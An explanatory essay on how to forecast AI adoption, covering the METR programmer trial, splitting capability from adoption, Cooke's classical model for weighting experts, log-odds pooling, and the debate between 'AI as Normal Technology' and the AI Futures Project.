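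METR thought both figures probably understated the gain, and decided to redesign the experiment. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, presumably the ones on which AI helped most. So the forecasts of a large speed-up were wrong for the tools available at the time, but may have become more accurate within a year or so.

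### Capability, use and effect

The people who built speech recognition systems expected them to be adopted sooner than they were, and by 2009 they were underestimating how fast the technology would improve. Experts surveyed about AI have also underestimated progress, on a larger scale. Whether they have also expected adoption too soon depends on whether one looks at how much AI is used or at the effects of that use.

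AI use has grown faster than forecast. According to Todd, most people on the institute's panel expected workers to be using AI for 4% of their tasks at the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

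Medical insiders rarely underestimated use in this way, probably because their technologies faced more obstacles. A hospital couldn't use a PACS until it had bought the system, wired it to every scanner and retrained the staff, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, often without asking anyone. AI use has grown much more slowly where it depends on a licence, a payer or a liable professional, as with the radiologists whom Hinton expected software to replace. Revenue should also be read with some care, because it measures what customers pay and not what they gain. American clinics kept paying for CAD for years after studies had found no benefit.

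Experts and the most outspoken commentators have differed in their forecasts of AI's economic effects. Todd reports that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and that there has been none. They deserve only modest credit, since predicting no change is easy and usually does well, as it did in the institute's tournament.

Some company leaders have forecast much more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks well-known predictions, lists one success among the five that had come due by September 2026. The success was a capability forecast, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad. The failures include predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would write 90% of code by the end of that year. Five predictions chosen for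 their prominence can't establish an error rate, and the site uses its own definition of success. Under Todd's rule of thumb, several of the failures would count as coming true a year or so late rather than as simply wrong.

Technology insiders have so far predicted AI's effects too early, as the medical cases would suggest. But the evidence is thin, and most of it comes from one small trial of programmers and a handful of public statements. Their error is also easier to excuse than the one about CAD. The Chicago group's software had been in use for most of a decade when the large studies failed to find a benefit, whereas the tools in METR's trial were a few months old, and newer ones had replaced them by the end of the year.

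## How much weight should expert testimony get in AI forecasts?

A forecaster who wants to know whether hospitals will let software read ordinary chest X-rays by 2035 can ask the software's developers, ask the radiologists who read them now, or look at how earlier technologies spread. The three answers will probably differ, and the forecaster should check that they address the same question before combining them.

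### Splitting the question

Hospitals can't adopt software that doesn't exist. The chance of adoption by a certain date is therefore the chance that the capability exists by then, multiplied by the chance that people adopt it in time if it does:

P(adoption by date) = P(capability by date) × P(adoption by date, given capability by date)

The second factor depends on when the capability arrives, so it helps to consider each possible arrival year separately. For example, technology insiders could estimate when software will be able to report normal chest X-rays on its own, and domain insiders could estimate how quickly half of hospitals would then start using it.

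| Year the software is ready | Technology insiders' probability | Chance that half of hospitals use it by 2035 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 2030 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| 2033 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Later or never | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.255 |

Technology insiders think there is an 80% chance that the software will be ready by 2033, but the chance of adoption by 2035 is about 26%. That chance would be 50% even if they were certain that the software would be ready in 2027. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists did not account for the chance that the software would be ready but not adopted.

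Technology insiders have the best evidence for the first column of probabilities, though the dates that AI researchers gave in surveys have mostly been too late. Domain insiders have the best evidence for the second column, and the history of earlier technologies provides a check on their estimates. Hospitals, for example, did not generally convert to PACS until about fifteen years after the first major meeting on it. Forecasting benefit requires a third factor, the chance that the technology helps once people use it, and trials give the best evidence on that.

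Scott Alexander forecast AI's capability and its adoption separately in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. He called the time between its arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gave a 25% chance that it would be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it would be shorter than ten.

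Multiplying the two 25% figures gives a 1 in 16 chance that AI arrives by 2027 and is doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. This assumes that an early arrival doesn't affect the length of the gap between arrival and adoption. The overall chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 is at least that high, since AI could also arrive in 2028 and spread in two years. If AI is doing little of this work in 2030, observers will be able to check whether Alexander was wrong about the capability or about the gap, which they could not do if he had given a single date for mass automation.

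### Testing the experts first

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding how much weight each expert should get, which he called the classical model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. The organisers ask each expert some questions from the field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, then use the results to weight the expert's answers to questions that nobody can check yet.

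For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges will contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, from lowest to highest.

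The first score measures calibration. If s is the share of true answers that fell in a band and p is the expected share, the method adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bands to get a distance D, which is zero when the shares match. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a distance at least that large by chance. With n questions, statisticians estimate this probability by comparing 2nD with the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas.

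The second score measures how informative the answers are. Narrower ranges score higher, because an expert who always gives very wide ranges will rarely be wrong but won't be much use. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the method can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two experts answer ten test questions. The true answers fall into Expert A's four bands 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. Expert B gives much narrower ranges, and the true answers fall into B's bands 2, 2, 3 and 3 times.

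| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers inside the 90% range | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.028 |
| Share of the weight | 96% | 4% |

Expert B's answers are twice as informative, but this hardly matters because the calibration scores differ by a factor of nearly 50. Such differences between real experts are common. Resources, the magazine of a research institute where Cooke worked, reports that when some experts say they are 90% certain a value lies within a range, the chance that it does is less than 10%. Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

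The usual alternative to performance weights is to weight every expert equally. Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). Performance weights did better in all but one of the 33 studies. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours any method fitted to the answers.

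When performance weights were set on four-fifths of the test questions and judged on the rest, they still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on the product of the calibration and informativeness scores. Their advantage came from ranges that were about twice as informative, though their calibration was somewhat worse. The choice therefore depends on whether the client cares more about narrow ranges or about avoiding surprises.

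*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses other researchers' tests of this kind on Cooke's data. The way they split the questions can affect the result. Leaving out one question at a time puts performance weights at a disadvantage, because dropping a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the method then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to that question.

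The studies had only about eleven test questions each, so the scores are noisy. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges for ten questions still has a 7% chance of missing three or more. Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method also takes a lot of work. Someone has to write good test questions, and the experts have to learn to state ranges.

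For AI, the harder problem is finding test questions that resemble the forecast. Before survey results come out, organisers could ask radiologists what share of hospitals used a certain tool last year. They could also ask AI researchers to predict next quarter's benchmark scores. Good answers would show that an expert knows the current situation and the limits of that knowledge, but not that the expert can forecast as far ahead as 2040. Still, a short test is better evidence than reputation, which barely predicted accuracy in the workshops that Burgman's team ran.

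### Combining the answers in log-odds

Suppose a forecaster has three probabilities for the same adoption question: 0.7 from a technology insider, 0.3 from a domain insider, and 0.2 from the reference class of similar past technologies. The forecaster can average these probabilities directly or average their log-odds.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. The forecaster multiplies each source's log-odds by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the results. Here the forecaster gives the domain insider the largest weight.

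| Source | Probability | Log-odds | Weight | Weight × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology insider | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Domain insider | 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.5 | −0.42 |
| Reference class | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.3 | −0.42 |
| Sum | | | 1.0 | −0.67 |

Turning the sum back into a probability gives 1/(1 + e^0.67), or about 0.34. Different weights give quite different answers.

| Technology insider's weight | Domain insider's weight | Reference class's weight | Log-odds pooling | Plain average |
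|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Changing the weights moves the answer by as much as 34 percentage points, compared with about one for changing the method. For probabilities like these, the choice of weights deserves most of the attention.

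The method used to combine expert forecasts matters more for unlikely events. If one expert gives 10% and another gives 0.1%, the plain average is about 5% and log-odds pooling gives about 1%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster could reasonably act on a 5% risk and ignore a 1% risk.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on a forum about reasoning, argues for taking the plain average of experts' probabilities. In its example, two experts give 10% and 1%, and a listener thinks that one of them is right and that each is equally likely to be that one. The correct probability is then the plain average, 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

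The case for pooling log-odds is that evidence adds up on that scale. Suppose that new evidence doubles the odds of adoption in everyone's view. With log-odds pooling, the result is 0.51 whether the three sources update before the forecaster pools their answers or the forecaster updates after pooling. With the plain average, the result is 0.50 if the sources update first and 0.52 if the forecaster pools first. The difference is small here, but it means that the forecast depends on the order of two harmless steps. Elkin and Pettigrew survey these and other rules in *Opinion Pooling*, and philosophers have not agreed on which is best. The plain average suits a listener who suspects that one expert is simply mistaken, while log-odds pooling suits one who thinks that each expert has some of the evidence.

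Neither method can correct for forecasts that answer different questions. If the technology insider's 0.7 was the chance that the software will *work*, pooling it with two adoption forecasts would make the result too high. The forecaster should instead multiply it by the chance of adoption if the software works, as in the split forecast.

### Asking better questions

Better ways of asking for forecasts can also make them more accurate. The strongest evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won so decisively that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

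*Better forecasting* lists three distinctive features of the project's approach. The project trained its forecasters, gave extra weight to those with the best records, and "extremised" the combined forecast by pushing it away from 50%. Extremising makes sense when each person holds a different piece of the evidence, because the average of many half-informed opinions is too close to 50%. It multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by a number greater than 1. Multiplying by 1.5 would lower the forecast of 0.34 to 0.27.

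AI experts who read the same papers and look at the same benchmarks share most of their evidence, so their agreement is no reason for extra confidence. The questions in the forecasting tournament concerned events between a month and a year away, so the forecasters soon learned how they had done. The results are a good guide to forecasting next year's benchmark scores but a weaker one for adoption in 2040.

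Researchers who forecast health technologies often use Delphi surveys, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasting methods for new health technologies, reports evidence that repeated rounds can improve accuracy. It also describes an analysis of German and Austrian technology surveys from the 1990s, in which people who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat less knowledgeable. Giving more weight to experts with higher self-ratings would therefore shift the forecast towards earlier dates.

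In a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Savage and colleagues proposed combining the judgments of technical experts with those of people who understand adoption and public policy, and repeating the process. They did so because technology experts have been found to be often seriously overconfident, with true values falling outside the ranges they give too often. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that might shape a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

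The wider ranges are encouraging, because a forecaster who thinks about insurers and regulators should be less sure of a date. In Cooke's terms, wider ranges lower the information score, and they raise the calibration score only if the original ranges were too narrow. Retrospective studies suggest that they usually are. But the pilot measured only the width of the ranges, and nobody can check their accuracy until the forecast dates arrive. It therefore didn't test whether briefings make forecasts of timing more accurate, which is what most people want from an AI forecast.

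### Is past adoption a guide to AI?

The reference class of earlier technologies had 30% of the weight in the pooled forecast. Some people think it should get far more in AI forecasts, and others think it should get almost none.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate new AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's decisions to use those products. Each step has its own pace, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

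Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that neither disappointment with a new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They expect the remaining obstacles to adoption to be workers' habits, the structure of organisations and the law. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the cost of not modernising it.

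Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people, for example by predicting crime or setting insurance premiums. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. They also described a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms had also performed worse in practice than in tests.

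*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes between having access to a tool and using it. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

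#### The case that AI is different

The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious organisations, when the boldest users will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan just types the question. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a figure that one of the group's members, a doctor in California, found plausible.

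Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. This survey and the one that found 76% covered different doctors and asked different questions, but the gap between them shows how much judgments of how fast AI is being adopted depend on what counts as use.

The AI Futures Project's second argument is that AI can help with its own adoption. Because AI understands ordinary language and is good at many tasks, a worker can use it as a lawyer uses a paralegal, with little training. The project's members also expect AI to help companies deal with bureaucracy and redesign factories. AI differs from PACS in this respect, since a film scanner could not teach a surgeon how to use it. But OpenAI sends engineers to help clients such as the tractor maker John Deere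 use AI, which suggests that large organisations still need a lot of human help.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, dismisses diffusion lag, the time a technology takes to spread, as "cope for missing capabilities" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks companies have made little use of AI outside coding because it can't yet pick up skills and context on the job as people do. He expects AI that can do this within a decade or two, and thinks its effects will be enormous.

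Patel and Narayanan could both have predicted slow change in 2026, but their reasons lead to different forecasts of what happens next. If Patel is right, adoption will follow quickly once AI can learn on the job, and a forecaster should mostly ask technology insiders. If Narayanan is right, adoption will still lag, and people who run hospitals and law firms have more useful evidence. The history of radiology fits Narayanan better, because film stayed in use for years after digital images were good enough for some uses. But Patel could fairly answer that no PACS or CAD program could learn on the job.

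The AI Futures Project's third argument is that AI companies can adopt AI first, using their own models to do AI research without waiting for a regulator, an insurer or a hospital board. If AI improves itself in this way, the group expects such a large jump in ability that the history of hospital software would no longer be relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until" there is such a jump.

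Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that the break is close. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they report an experiment in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They also point to a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has improved quickly, and messier ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss how the need for real-world testing limits progress. A system for driving cars or booking trips has to fail in the real world to learn from its failures, and people may not want to be its test subjects. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so future AI may need far less experience than today's.

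#### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both camps. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that AI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They therefore disagree partly about when strong AGI will arrive. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

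They agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, but within a year of that forecast, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The forecast could be defended on the grounds that mathematics is not science, or that people had chosen the problems. Even so, this shows that agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee a forecast is right when both sides rely on the same recent evidence.

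The record of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the *AI 2027* team, supports separating forecasts about a technology from forecasts about its social effects. In 2021 he wrote an essay predicting what the world would look like up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but report that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. This assessment comes from his opponents, but it matches the record in medicine.

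The best reference class depends on who has to agree before a new tool goes into use. Consumer software is the better comparison for a chatbot that an office worker can start using alone, and PACS and EHRs are better for software that signs radiology reports. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. In the pooled example, raising the reference class's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the forecast from 0.34 to 0.44.

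### Unreleased models and commercial interests

People inside AI companies can also see models before the public does, so their forecasts for the next year or so should get extra weight. A Microsoft scientist had this advantage in January 2016 when predicting that machines would soon match people at recognising speech. But seeing a model early doesn't help them predict whether a hospital will have the budget for it. Outsiders also can't check what these insiders have seen, and the companies decide what to reveal.

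AI companies profit if customers and investors expect rapid change. Kapoor and colleagues say that many of these companies' chief executives believe superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and that they predict a century of progress in a few years. The AI Futures Project also has an interest in predicting rapid change, because it is best known for a scenario in which everything happens quickly. People who expect slow change have interests too, including radiologists who doubt AI and have jobs to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book about their framework, and in November 2026 they founded a research organisation with "bottlenecks" in its name.

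Ignoring everyone with a stake in the subject would leave almost nobody who knows it, and commercial interest was a poor guide to which of the older forecasts were wrong. It is more useful to look for statements that go against the speaker's own interests. Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, makes one in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, where he calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians published by How to Think About Technology (2026), reached a similar conclusion, but it is weaker evidence by this test because historians have nothing to lose by finding that the present resembles the past.

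The three *AI 2027* forecasters also pushed back their median dates by two to four years within about seven months of publishing the scenario that made them famous. The new dates may still be wrong, but people who were only protecting their reputations would have had little reason to change them.
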